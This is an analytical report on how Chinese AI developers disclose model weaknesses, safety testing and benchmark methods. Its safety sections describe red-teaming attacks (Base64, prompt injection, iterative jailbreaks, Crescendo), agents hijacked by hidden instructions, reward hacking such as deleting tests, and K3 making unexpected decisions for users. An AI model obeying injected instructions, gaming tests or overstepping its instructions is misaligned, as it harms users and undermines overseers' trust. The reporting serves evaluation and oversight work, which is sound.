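Most of the weaknesses developers list concern everyday use. Moonshot AI names three in its launch post for K3. K3 relies on having its own earlier reasoning throughout a conversation, so its answers may become "highly unstable" if the software leaves this reasoning out or if the user switches to K3 from another model partway through. K3 may also make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are unclear, which Moonshot attributes to training on long, difficult tasks. Moonshot also says that users have a noticeably worse experience with K3 than with Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol.

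The first two failures are specific enough for a company to act on. It can check whether its software passes on the earlier reasoning and state the limits of a task more clearly. Moonshot gives no measurements for any of the three, so outsiders can't tell how often K3 oversteps its instructions. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that Moonshot changed the attention mechanism again for K3.1 Pro, so the list may be out of date for Moonshot's newest model.

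On hard problems, or when a tool was poorly described, K2 could write so much that its answer was cut off. It could also do worse on some tasks if the user had switched on tools it didn't need. Tencent's model card for Hy4 preview and DeepSeek's report on V4 also mention overlong reasoning, so this seems to be a common fault of recent models.

DeepSeek appears to have tested V4-Pro for such faults more systematically than Moonshot tested K3. It had people compare V4-Pro's work with that of Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 professional tasks in Chinese from 13 industries, without telling them which model had produced which. V4-Pro won or tied 63% of the comparisons, but it sometimes ignored formatting instructions, was weaker at condensing long texts and made poorly designed slides. On the hardest writing prompts, it lost to the older Claude Opus 4.5, 45.9% to 52.0%.

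DeepSeek also asked 85 of its own developers and researchers whether V4-Pro was ready to be their main coding model. Just over half said yes, 39% leaned towards yes and fewer than 9% said no. Respondents complained that the model made trivial mistakes, misread prompts and reasoned too much. Employees may go easy on their own company's product, so their specific complaints are more informative than their overall approval.

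In the limitations section for V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek gives an unusual warning that the model may not match leading closed models on the most difficult problems, even though its benchmark scores are close to theirs. DeepSeek also warns that two of the model's memory-saving methods could cause errors in situations the company hasn't tested. One method picks which earlier text to use and could pick the wrong text. The other only approximately restores the model's short-term memory when a conversation resumes.

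DeepSeek sounds more confident in the introduction to the same report, where it writes that the model can complete "over 95% of real-world tasks". The introduction does not explain how DeepSeek arrived at that number. Readers who see only the first pages would get a more favourable impression of the model.

ByteDance reported that Seed1.5-VL, its 2025 model for images and text, had trouble counting objects, understanding spatial relationships and solving puzzles such as mazes. Researchers can test each of these abilities separately, which makes the weaknesses easier to work on than a general gap in user experience.

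### Corrections after release

Developers often correct mistakes on the download page or in a release note, where readers of the technical report may never see them. DeepSeek corrected the example code for V3.2-Exp in November 2025, about seven weeks after releasing the model. The code had put some numbers in the wrong order when it encoded each token's position in the text. The error affected the component that picks which earlier tokens to use, and DeepSeek warned that it could have made the model perform worse. The weights were fine, but anyone who tested the model with the faulty code might have recorded scores that were too low.

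Moonshot fixed a similar mistake in July 2025, a few days after it released K2. The bug was in the chat template, which turns a conversation into the format the model expects, and it broke conversations in which K2 used tools several times. Researchers who had tested K2 as an agent before the fix needed to repeat their tests.

DeepSeek disclosed less about two problems in V3.1. Users had noticed that the model sometimes mixed languages or inserted stray characters. In September 2025 DeepSeek released an update, V3.1-Terminus, said that it had reduced both problems, and told users to switch to it. DeepSeek did not explain what had caused the problems, so other developers could not use the announcement to avoid them.

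### What each company admits

The table gives one example of each kind for each company. A dash means that an item is unconfirmed as of December 2026, not that the company admits nothing. The table leaves out Baidu because all four of its items are unconfirmed.

| Company | Training problems | Dropped methods | Weaknesses | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | – | – | Overlong reasoning (Hy4 preview) | – |
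| ByteDance | Crashes in reinforcement learning (Seed1.5-Thinking) | – | Counting and spatial puzzles (Seed1.5-VL) | – |
| Ant | Loss spikes and differences between chips (Ling-Plus) | – | – | – |
| Xiaomi | Mathematics scores fell while coding scores rose (MiMo-7B) | Penalty for mixing languages (MiMo-7B) | – | – |
| Meituan | Setback after a sudden change of data, in preliminary experiments (LongCat-Flash) | – | – | – |
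| DeepSeek | Recurring loss spikes (V4) | Step-by-step scoring and tree search (R1) | Formatting and summaries (V4-Pro) | Error in example code (V3.2-Exp) |
| Moonshot | Exploding attention logits (K2) | Starting from an existing image model (K3) | Unexpected decisions (K3) | Broken chat template (K2) |
| MiniMax | Mismatch between two programs (M1) | Linear attention (M2) | – | – |

The table has examples of all four kinds of failure from both DeepSeek and Moonshot, but of no more than two from any large company. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because there could be further admissions where the table has a dash. The startups also describe training problems in more detail, at least for very large models. For example, Ant says that small changes caused loss spikes, while Moonshot gives the size of the logits and a formula for controlling them.

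### Problems that come with a solution

Companies also use many of these passages to promote their own methods or products. Moonshot describes the exploding logits to introduce QK-Clip, and its report's abstract presents training on 15.5 trillion tokens with "zero loss spike" as an achievement. ByteDance mentions its crashes just before presenting its methods for preventing them. In the K3 post, Moonshot's advice on missing reasoning is to use compatible software "such as Kimi Code", which is its own product.

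Developers have good reasons to describe a problem only after solving it, because admitting an unsolved fault could put off customers and investors, while explaining a fix shows skill. So their reports probably leave out most of the problems they never solved, as well as abandoned training runs. Moonshot's smooth loss curve for K2 covers the final run and can't show whether there were earlier attempts.

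The same selection affects which remedies are reported. DeepSeek describes two that stabilized V4 and only one that failed, which was going back to a saved copy. If the two successes were the only other remedies it tried, other developers have good reason to copy them, but if it tried 20, the successes are more likely to depend on details of V4. DeepSeek also doesn't report a run of V4 without the two remedies for comparison.

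Admissions of unsolved problems are the least useful as advertising. DeepSeek gained little by writing that it doesn't understand its own remedies. MiniMax had promoted linear attention as a major advantage of its earlier models, so its explanation of why M2 dropped it was embarrassing to publish. Xiaomi reported a language penalty that didn't work. Even these admissions may have helped the companies, since researchers tend to respect candour and may want to work for a developer that shows it.

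The technical detail is no less useful if the motive for publishing it is self-serving. Other developers can test QK-Clip whatever Moonshot's reasons were, and they do learn from one another's reports. DeepSeek took the idea of limiting SwiGLU's values from OpenAI. For V4.1-Flash, it applied Muon separately to each attention head, and it cites K3 as further evidence that this works. Admissions are most useful when they explain how to reproduce the failure, because other developers can then check whether the remedy works on their own models.

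## What do they say about safety testing?

Safety tests cover misuse and models that act against their users' wishes, whereas most of the faults that developers admit concern everyday use, such as overlong reasoning. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Meituan have published results on how often a model gives harmful answers. Results on dangerous abilities are much rarer, and none of the nine companies is known to have published separate results on deception or political content.

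A test of harmful answers measures how often a model refuses requests it should refuse, such as for help with a crime. A test of dangerous abilities measures how much a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological or chemical weapon if it tried. Neither test can replace the other, because a very capable model may refuse almost everything and a weak one may agree to everything. Ability matters more when the weights are open, because people who download a model can train it to stop refusing.

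Tests for deception and loss of control check whether a model misleads people, hides what it is doing or tries to escape human control. In China, safety tests also check whether a model's answers on political topics stay within limits set by the Communist Party.

### How Moonshot tested Kimi K2

Moonshot describes its red-teaming, or testing by simulated attack, in *Kimi K2*. It used Promptfoo, an open-source program that writes hostile prompts and analyses the answers. The tests covered 47 topics in five groups: harmful content, crime, misinformation, privacy and security.

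Moonshot tested the model on each topic with plain requests, requests encoded in a different set of characters (Base64), requests with an added instruction meant to override the model's rules (prompt injection), and requests reworded automatically over many attempts (iterative jailbreak). It also used Crescendo, a method in which a conversation starts innocently and escalates.

Moonshot generated three English prompts for each combination of topic and attack, and three in Chinese where the tool allowed it. People reviewed the answers in several rounds, and the same reviewer judged all the answers within a test set. The table gives the percentage of K2's answers that passed.

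| Group | Plain request | Base64 | Prompt injection | Iterative jailbreak | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 98.0 | 100 | 93.1 | 92.2 | 64.7 |
| Crime | 100 | 97.0 | 75.8 | 57.6 | 56.1 |
| Misinformation | 97.3 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 64.0 | 85.7 |
| Privacy | 100 | 100 | 88.3 | 76.7 | 96.7 |
| Security | 77.8 | 82.9 | 87.8 | 43.9 | 68.3 |

K2 passed every test that made a plain request for help with crime, but only a little over half of those in which the attacker repeatedly reworded the request or built up to it. Moonshot ran the same tests on three other open-weight models. The next table shows each model's average result across the five kinds of attack.

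| Group | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 89.6 | 82.4 | 89.4 | 91.7 |
| Crime | 77.3 | 66.7 | 63.6 | 81.7 |
| Misinformation | 88.8 | 75.8 | 91.2 | 87.2 |
| Privacy | 92.3 | 99.7 | 98.0 | 97.7 |
| Security | 72.2 | 81.0 | 62.4 | 87.0 |
| All five groups | 84.0 | 81.1 | 80.9 | 89.1 |

Qwen3 did best overall and K2 came second. In its discussion, Moonshot highlights the comparison most favorable to K2, harmful content under the iterative jailbreak, where K2 passed 92% and the other models passed between 67% and 75%. Moonshot doesn't comment on privacy under the same attack, where K2 came last with 77% and the others passed at least 93%.

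The published percentages for the iterative jailbreak are consistent with 66 prompts, six for each of eleven crime topics. K2 passed 38 of them and Qwen3 passed 35, a difference that could easily be chance. DeepSeek-V3 passed only 14, a gap that is unlikely to be chance.

Moonshot publishes results only for whole groups of topics. Chemical and biological weapons are one of the 11 crime topics, and political opinions are one of the 11 misinformation topics, so readers can't tell how K2 did on either. Even if Moonshot published separate results, six prompts per attack would be little evidence for judging a weapons risk, and they would show only whether K2 refused, not how much it knows about these weapons.

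The report also lists limits of the method. Reviewers' judgements are partly subjective, and some of the tests suit agents with tools better than a plain language model. A hostile prompt can lose its meaning after many rewordings, in which case the model passes by answering a harmless question.

K2's safety disclosure on harmful answers is "enough to check" because anyone can run Promptfoo on the downloaded weights with the topics and attacks that Moonshot lists. Their percentages would differ somewhat from Moonshot's because their prompts and reviewers would be different.

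### Meituan's test gives K2 much lower marks

Meituan published safety scores for LongCat-Flash in September 2025, about six weeks after Moonshot first posted its report on K2. Meituan used its own questions in four categories and had people check their quality. The scores are percentages, and higher is safer.

| Category | LongCat-Flash | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3 | Kimi K2 | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
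|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 84.0 | 82.8 | 80.8 | 53.9 | 56.2 | 66.6 |
| Crime | 91.2 | 87.8 | 89.1 | 77.2 | 81.6 | 87.6 |
| Misinformation | 81.7 | 83.2 | 77.8 | 42.7 | 45.5 | 54.9 |
| Privacy | 94.0 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 96.4 | 98.8 | 100 |

LongCat-Flash came first in two categories and last in privacy. Meituan does not publish the questions or say how many there were. The privacy scores would all be consistent with a set of 83 questions. If that was the number, LongCat-Flash got 78 right and DeepSeek-V3.1 got 82, so only a few answers put LongCat-Flash last.

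K2 scored 53.9% on harmful content in Meituan's test, but in Moonshot's test it passed 98% of plain requests and 64.7% under the most effective attack. The two companies may have asked about different things or judged the answers differently. Meituan sorts requests into more than 40 risk categories and prescribes one of five responses, from full help to outright refusal. It trained LongCat-Flash to follow this policy. If it also graded the test by this policy, models trained to follow other policies would lose points for answers that their own developers consider correct.

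Safety scores from different companies' reports can't be ranked together. Meituan's grade is "partial" because outsiders don't have the test questions or the marking rules.

ByteDance used a public test for Seed-OSS, its open-weight model. The model card gives a score of 75.6 on AIR-Bench, a set of 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories that researchers drew from government regulations and company policies. Anyone can obtain the prompts, unlike Meituan's private questions. About a quarter of the answers fell short, but ByteDance gives no breakdown by risk, so readers can't tell whether those answers were about fraud, weapons or something much milder. It also gives no AIR-Bench scores for the models it compares Seed-OSS with elsewhere in the table. ByteDance's disclosure is also rated "partial".

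### DeepSeek tested R1 with and without its filter

DeepSeek published its fullest safety evaluation in the supplement to the *Nature* paper on R1, eight months after releasing the model. According to *Nature*'s news report, DeepSeek added information on safety in response to reviewers' comments.

The supplement describes a filter that DeepSeek runs alongside R1 in its own service. The filter first checks each conversation against a list of risky terms. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation and a set of safety rules to DeepSeek-V3, which determines whether to withdraw the answer. People who download R1 don't get this filter and would have to build their own, so DeepSeek tested the model both with and without it.

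DeepSeek tested R1 on six public benchmarks, which cover dangerous requests, social bias and refusals of harmless questions. It also wrote 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, on 28 subjects ranging from discrimination to crime. It compared R1 with models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Qwen2.5. R1 did fairly well on most of the public benchmarks but was clearly weak on copyright, often reproducing song lyrics when it should have refused.

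In another test, covering 50 languages, R1 gave safe answers 74.2% of the time without the filter and 85.9% with it. GPT-4o scored 75.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 88.3%.

R1's worst results came from the jailbreak tests. DeepSeek combined its own test questions with 2,232 jailbreak instructions, texts meant to make a model ignore its rules. Without the filter, the jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from about 25% to about 86%, while with the filter it stayed below 10%. DeepSeek concluded that R1 by itself was about as safe as the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and advised people who run the model themselves to add similar controls.

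An outside test supports the unflattering part of DeepSeek's account. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, examined a later version of R1. It ran the downloaded weights on its own computers, without DeepSeek's filter. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, the model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. DeepSeek had used different questions and an earlier version, but its own figure was close to CAISI's.

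CAISI also tested agents, which DeepSeek's supplement does not cover. It hid malicious instructions in material the agents read while working, to see whether they would abandon the user's task and follow the instructions. Agents built on R1 were on average 12 times as likely to do so as agents built on the American models, a risk that affects even users with no bad intentions.

R1's safety disclosure is "enough to check" for harmful answers, because the benchmarks are public and the method is clear. Few developers have published figures as damaging as the rise to 86%, and DeepSeek might not have done so without peer review.

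### The V4 report has no safety evaluation

DeepSeek did not continue this in its next major report, *DeepSeek-V4*, whose contents page lists no section on safety. DeepSeek tested V4 on knowledge, reasoning, long texts and tool use, and then on Chinese writing, search, office work and coding. The report's closing discussion of limitations doesn't mention misuse.

The report does mention security when it describes the sandboxes where DeepSeek trained V4 to use tools. DeepSeek isolated some of them more strongly for sensitive work. This protects DeepSeek's own computers and does not affect what V4 will do for a user.

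V4 therefore gets "nothing" for safety, as V3 did. FAR.AI, an outside research organisation, tested V4-Pro. Its *Security Stress Test* describes the model's safeguards as brittle and points out that nobody can patch copies already downloaded.

The next table lists the published evaluations. It omits Baidu, Ant, Xiaomi and MiniMax because the safety results in their latest reports are unconfirmed as of December 2026. A dash marks any other unconfirmed item.

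| Model | What the developer published | Models compared | Safety grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 (Tencent) | Safety card with methods, results and known risks | – | – |
| Seed-OSS (ByteDance) | One score on a public test | None | Partial |
| LongCat-Flash (Meituan) | Scores on private questions in four categories | Five | Partial |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Public and private tests, jailbreaks, 50 languages | Several | Enough to check |
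| DeepSeek-V4 | No safety evaluation | None | Nothing |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | Red-teaming on 47 topics | Three | Enough to check |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | A cyber evaluation | – | – |

The two best-documented tests come from startups, but both cover models from 2025. Tencent is the only large company known to have published a separate safety card for a current flagship model, Hy4. If the results in that card are as full as press coverage suggests, Tencent now discloses more about safety than DeepSeek does for V4.

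### Kimi K3 and cyberattacks

Moonshot's technical report on K3 appears to include a cyber-capability evaluation, because third-party research notes on the model list one separately from outside testers' results. The evaluation's test set, comparison models and results are unconfirmed as of December 2026.

On 23 July, a week after K3's launch and before its weights came out, two government bodies, CAISI (2026) and the UK's AI Security Institute, published preliminary results from their own joint test. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations, including developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw.

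K3 was clearly less capable than the leading American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American model. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. CAISI took this as evidence that it could autonomously attack small, poorly defended networks if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. A real network would be harder to attack, because the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

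The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure the most those models could do. The scores therefore compare abilities and don't show how often the American models would refuse such work in normal use. The finding about safeguards applies only to K3. It would be more serious for a stronger model, but K3's weights are public, so any safeguard Moonshot later adds to its own service won't reach copies people already have.

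The security company Irregular reached a similar view of K3's abilities in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 recovered from failed approaches more consistently than GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model. It also solved some tasks from a set on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. The strongest closed models still did clearly better on the hardest tasks.

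Moonshot seems to have responded to such concerns. In late October, Wagner and Lindblad reported in *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, that Moonshot was curbing cyber offence with Kimi. K3.1 Pro was released around then, so the July finding may no longer describe Moonshot's newest model.

None of the nine companies is known to have run a biological or chemical counterpart to these cyber tests. Moonshot's prompts about chemical and biological weapons tested only whether K2 would refuse. A proper test of ability would, for instance, give the model laboratory problems that stop most amateurs and compare its answers with those of experts. Developers have a good reason to withhold the questions, since they could help an attacker, but could still publish the method, the number of questions and the score.

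### Deception and loss of control

Concordia AI fills part of this gap with a monitoring platform that tests models from many developers on cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. For each area it calculates a risk index, which goes up when a model becomes more capable and down when its safeguards improve. Most of the companies' own tests measure capabilities and safeguards separately or leave them out.

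According to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, an early summary of the results, the highest index reached by any model rose over one year in all four areas:

| Area | Rise in the highest risk index |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 50% |
| Biological risks | 38% |
| Cyberattacks | 31% |
| Chemical risks | 17% |

The index peaked early in some areas for DeepSeek and MiniMax, then declined. It stayed low throughout for the GPT and Claude models, which are among the most capable, so the difference must come mainly from their safeguards. A developer can therefore lower the index without making its models weaker.

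In May 2026, according to headlines collected by Wagner and Lindblad, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Part of that rise may be due to changes in method, since Concordia had launched a new version of the platform in July. It also published its wider yearly survey, *State of AI Safety in China (2026)*, that month.

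None of the nine companies is known to have published a comparable test of its own. DeepSeek has come closest, with its work on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, an agent told to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests. Wagner and Lindblad reported in October on how DeepSeek reduces this behaviour in agents. Reward hacking can involve deception, but a developer may want to reduce it mainly because it spoils training. A description of a remedy is also less informative than measurements of how often the behaviour occurs before and after the remedy is applied.

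### Political content is tested but not published

Chinese regulators test for political content. Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* reports that agreement with the Party's definition of safety is a substantial part of the tests set by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which makes it easy to group political stability with protection from dangerous technology.

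China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns against assuming that Chinese and Western developers mean the same thing when they promise safeguards. It argues that the Communist Party's goals constrain what companies and scientists can do, and that parts of the official Chinese idea of safety would count as unsafe in freer societies. A Chinese company could therefore truthfully report that its model had passed a safety test, and readers abroad could misunderstand what the test covered.

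The companies avoid the subject of political censorship in their reports. Moonshot tested K2 on "political opinions", but that topic comes from Promptfoo, which was not written for Chinese rules, and Moonshot reports the result only as part of the average for misinformation. Neither Meituan's four categories nor DeepSeek's description of its 28 subjects includes a score for political censorship.

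Outsiders can measure some of it. In the same September 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in the outcome, and deciding which narratives are misleading takes judgement. But the models' weights are public, so others can test them with similar questions.

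This omission may be a practical problem for companies outside China. A company building a news or education service on one of these models needs to know which subjects the model avoids or distorts, in which languages, and whether the behaviour comes from the weights or from a filter that runs only in China. None of the published evaluations includes this information.

### DeepSeek's grades in the AI Safety Index

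The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates whole companies. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Of the companies compared here, they graded only DeepSeek. The table also includes Alibaba, again as a stand-in for the large companies, and Anthropic, which ranked highest.

| Area | DeepSeek | Alibaba Cloud | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
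| Risk assessment | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | D- | C- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | F | D- | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | B |
| Information sharing | D- | D | B+ |
| Overall | F | D- | C+ |

DeepSeek fell from a D in the previous edition to an F. The panel's main recommendation to DeepSeek was to publish a safety framework, which sets out what risks would lead a company to hold back a model and who makes that decision. The panel also criticized DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, for "complete passivity" in leaving the most serious risks to government guidance.

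These grades cover much more than technical reports, including whistleblower protection, military use and the company's position on regulation. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not fill in the optional survey, so both may have practices that the panel didn't know about. The American company xAI and the French company Mistral also failed.

Alibaba does better than DeepSeek on safety disclosure, although DeepSeek scored higher in Stanford's transparency index. The Future of Life Institute credits Alibaba with being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, while DeepSeek has published little on the subject. A company can therefore be fairly open about chips and GPU-hours and still get a failing grade for safety. Because this compares only one technology giant with one startup, it doesn't show whether large companies generally do better on safety disclosure.

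### Do the companies test without publishing?

A developer could reply that companies may run safety tests without describing them in their reports. There is good evidence for this, because a company must run safety tests and file the results with the authorities before it can offer a chatbot to the public in China. Companies such as Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, whose chatbots are very widely used, must therefore have results that never appear in a technical report.

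State institutes also test the models. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated research institute, has tested models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. It also tested DeepSeek-R1 jointly with Ant, a DeepSeek competitor, and has invited companies to register for its 2026 evaluations.

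CAICT's tests also now cover more than offensive answers. The second version of its benchmark adds deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. An earlier issue reported that most of the coding models CAICT tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. A Chinese institution had therefore published this kind of finding before CAISI published a similar one about K3.

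There is less evidence of unpublished tests inside the companies. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post, citing an unnamed source, reported that DeepSeek had tested its models for "frontier risks", including self-replication and cyberattacks. DeepSeek did not publish any results. The report is plausible, but it does not establish which models DeepSeek tested or how well they did.

ByteDance's organization chart reveals even less about safety testing. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a department on the same level as the Seed team, led by a former TikTok executive who had overseen platform responsibility. It lists the department's work as finding, generating, cleaning and evaluating training data. ByteDance may also test models there, but the department's name isn't evidence that it does.

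In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Tencent and Baidu, signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance. They promised to red-team their models, set up safety teams and be more transparent. MiniMax joined the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments, first agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul, whose signatories promised to publish a safety framework. It was not among the 12 companies whose frameworks the research organisation METR listed in 2025.

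Moonshot's and DeepSeek's published tests show that a company can red-team its models and disclose the results without obvious harm to its business. The commitments carry no penalty for breaking them. They also do not specify how much a signatory has to publish, so a company could fully keep its promise to test and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

Unpublished tests are of limited use to people who download these models. A regulator normally tests the finished service, including any filters the company runs around the model, but a download contains only the weights. Under jailbreaks, fewer than 10% of R1's answers were unsafe with the filters, compared with about 86% without them. A hospital or school that runs an open-weight model on its own computers needs to know the rate without filters, which DeepSeek has not published for V4.

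## How do the companies produce their benchmark scores?

Few of these companies publish safety results, but nearly all publish benchmark scores. Running a benchmark involves many choices, some of which can change a score by more than the gap between two competing models.

### How many attempts does the model get?

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub. A model has to change the code so that a set of tests passes. Moonshot ran Kimi K2 on it in three ways and listed Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison:

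| Procedure | Kimi K2 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One repair, without running tests | 51.8% | 50.2% |
| One attempt as an agent with a command line and an editor | 65.8% | 72.7% |
| Several attempts, with one selected | 71.6% | 80.2% |

For the 71.6% in the last row, K2 produced several candidate repairs for each problem and an internal "verifier" chose which one to submit. The extra attempts favour K2 only if readers compare this score with another model's single-attempt score. K2 looks almost level with Sonnet's single-attempt 72.7%, but Sonnet reached 80.2% when it too had several attempts. Moonshot puts single-attempt and multiple-attempt scores in separate rows, so its table is fair on this point. However, it does not give the number of attempts, and outsiders don't have the verifier, so they can try to repeat K2's single-attempt 65.8% but not the 71.6%.

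If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently had a 65.8% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed 99.5% of the time. K2 gained only 5.8 points, probably because it kept failing the same hard problems and because the verifier did not always pick a correct repair.

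Developers combine attempts in other ways too. "Pass@5" counts a problem as solved if any of five answers is right, which gives every model a higher score than a single attempt would. Averaging over many runs makes the score less dependent on luck without raising its expected value. Moonshot averaged K2's results on the AIME, a mathematics competition, over 64 runs, since each of the 30 questions is worth 3.3 percentage points. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) gives a model credit for a DynaMath problem only if it solves all ten variants. A model with an independent 95% chance of solving each variant would score about 60% under this rule.

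### Which harness?

K2's results on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, show how much the harness can affect scores. K2 trailed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by 25.0% to 30.3% in a public harness called Terminus, but led by 30.0% to 8.3% in Moonshot's own harness.

For Kimi K3, Moonshot's model card names the harness for most of the coding benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, K3 ran in Kimi Code, Moonshot's own coding program, while each competitor got its best score across harnesses:

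| Model | Score | Harness | Who published the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8 | Codex | OpenAI |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3 | Kimi Code | Moonshot |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.0 | Terminus 2 | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.6 | Terminus 2 | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4 | Codex | OpenAI |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.7 | Claude Code | Z.ai |

Using Kimi Code favours K3, because Moonshot can develop the model and the program to suit each other. Taking the best of several scores favours the competitors, because the highest of several noisy results is often partly lucky. The table therefore compares the models in different settings, each suited to its model. This is reasonable for a customer who will use each model with its usual software, but it doesn't measure the quality of the model alone.

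Moonshot also reports K3's scores with a second harness on two other benchmarks. On DeepSWE, K3 scored 67.5 with Kimi Code and 67.3 with the public mini-SWE-agent. On Moonshot's own Kimi Code Bench 2.0, it scored slightly higher with Anthropic's Claude Code (73.7) than with Kimi Code (72.9), and Moonshot put the lower score in its main table. K3 therefore seems to depend less on Moonshot's software than K2 did, although the card has no second-harness score for Terminal-Bench.

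DeepSeek tested V4 on coding in an internal harness with only two tools, a command line and a file editor. It argues that V4 doesn't depend on that harness, because the model also did well on two benchmarks that use a wide range of outside tools.

### How long may the model think?

A reasoning model usually scores higher when it can write more before answering. *DeepSeek-V4* gives V4-Pro's results at three settings, with limits of about 8,000, 128,000 and 384,000 tokens on knowledge and reasoning tests:

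| Benchmark | No thinking | High | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 72.9 | 89.1 | 90.1 |
| HMMT, February 2026 (mathematics) | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| Apex (very hard mathematics) | 0.4 | 27.4 | 38.3 |

Most of the gain on the first two benchmarks comes from turning thinking on, while on Apex the largest thinking budget adds another 11 points. DeepSeek compares V4-Pro at "Max" with competitors that are also at high settings, so the comparison doesn't obviously favour V4. But customers who choose a cheaper setting will get weaker performance than the headline scores suggest. The same applies to K3, whose card reports results only at maximum effort.

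K2 had no thinking mode at its release, so Moonshot switched off thinking in the competing models. It also capped most answers at 8,192 tokens. This was a fair test of quick answers, but it favoured K2 over models that would normally use a thinking mode on hard problems.

Prompts can have a similar effect. For mathematics problems, DeepSeek usually prompts the model to reason step by step. For V4-Pro at "Max", it used a longer prompt that also requires a rigorous proof of the answer, to "elicit deeper reasoning". If the competitors got only the usual prompt, this favoured V4. DeepSeek prints both prompts, so outsiders can measure the difference.

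### Limits on time, steps and memory

An agent can work for hours, so a developer has to decide when to stop it. A time limit favours fast models and fast computers, while a limit on steps favours models that do more in each step. DeepSeek allowed V4 up to 500 steps and 512,000 tokens of context on coding and search tasks.

PostTrainBench gives an agent a fixed time to train a small model, so faster hardware allows more training. Moonshot ran K3, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on H20 GPUs but copied the other models' scores from the official results, which use the much faster H100s. If Moonshot kept the official time limit, the slower hardware put K3 at a disadvantage, and its 2.3-point lead over GLM-5.2 may be an underestimate.

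Developers also choose what happens when an agent's notes and search results grow too long. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, K3 scored 91.2 when its harness condensed earlier material after 300,000 tokens. With its full million-token context and no condensing, it scored 90.4, the same score OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol. K3's lead in the main table therefore depends on condensing. Moonshot discloses both scores, but only in a note.

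### Whose scores are the competitors' scores?

A developer can copy a competitor's published score or run the competitor's model itself. Copying takes little work and avoids accusations that the developer tested the competitor's model badly, but the published score often comes from different test settings. Rerunning the tests gives every model the same settings, though these may suit the developer's own model best.

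On agentic tests, ByteDance Seed takes the higher of the official score and the result of its own test, so as not to underestimate competitors. This rule favours them. If the two results have independent random errors with the same standard deviation σ, the higher one will on average exceed the true score by

σ / √π ≈ 0.56σ.

If the standard deviation is 2 points, the competitor gains about 1.1 points. The rule helps less when a competitor has published no official score, because the result of ByteDance's own test is then the only score.

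The same model can have very different scores in two companies' reports. GPT-5.5 scores 83.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Moonshot's model card, but 73.8 in ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.1*, a product page that names no harness. Seed2.1 Pro scored 71.0, which is 2.8 points below GPT-5.5 on ByteDance's page but would be 12.4 points below it in Moonshot's table. ByteDance may have used a weaker harness for all the models, in which case Seed2.1 Pro could also score higher with a stronger one.

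Copied scores can also change quickly. Moonshot's launch post gave Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 the same score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 84.6. The later model card raises Fable 5's score to 88.0, which cuts K3's lead over it from 3.7 points to 0.3. Other changes helped K3. Its score on Toolathlon-Verified, a test of tool use, rose from 73.2 to 76.5 while the competitors' scores stayed the same, moving it past GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. The card gives no reason for either change.

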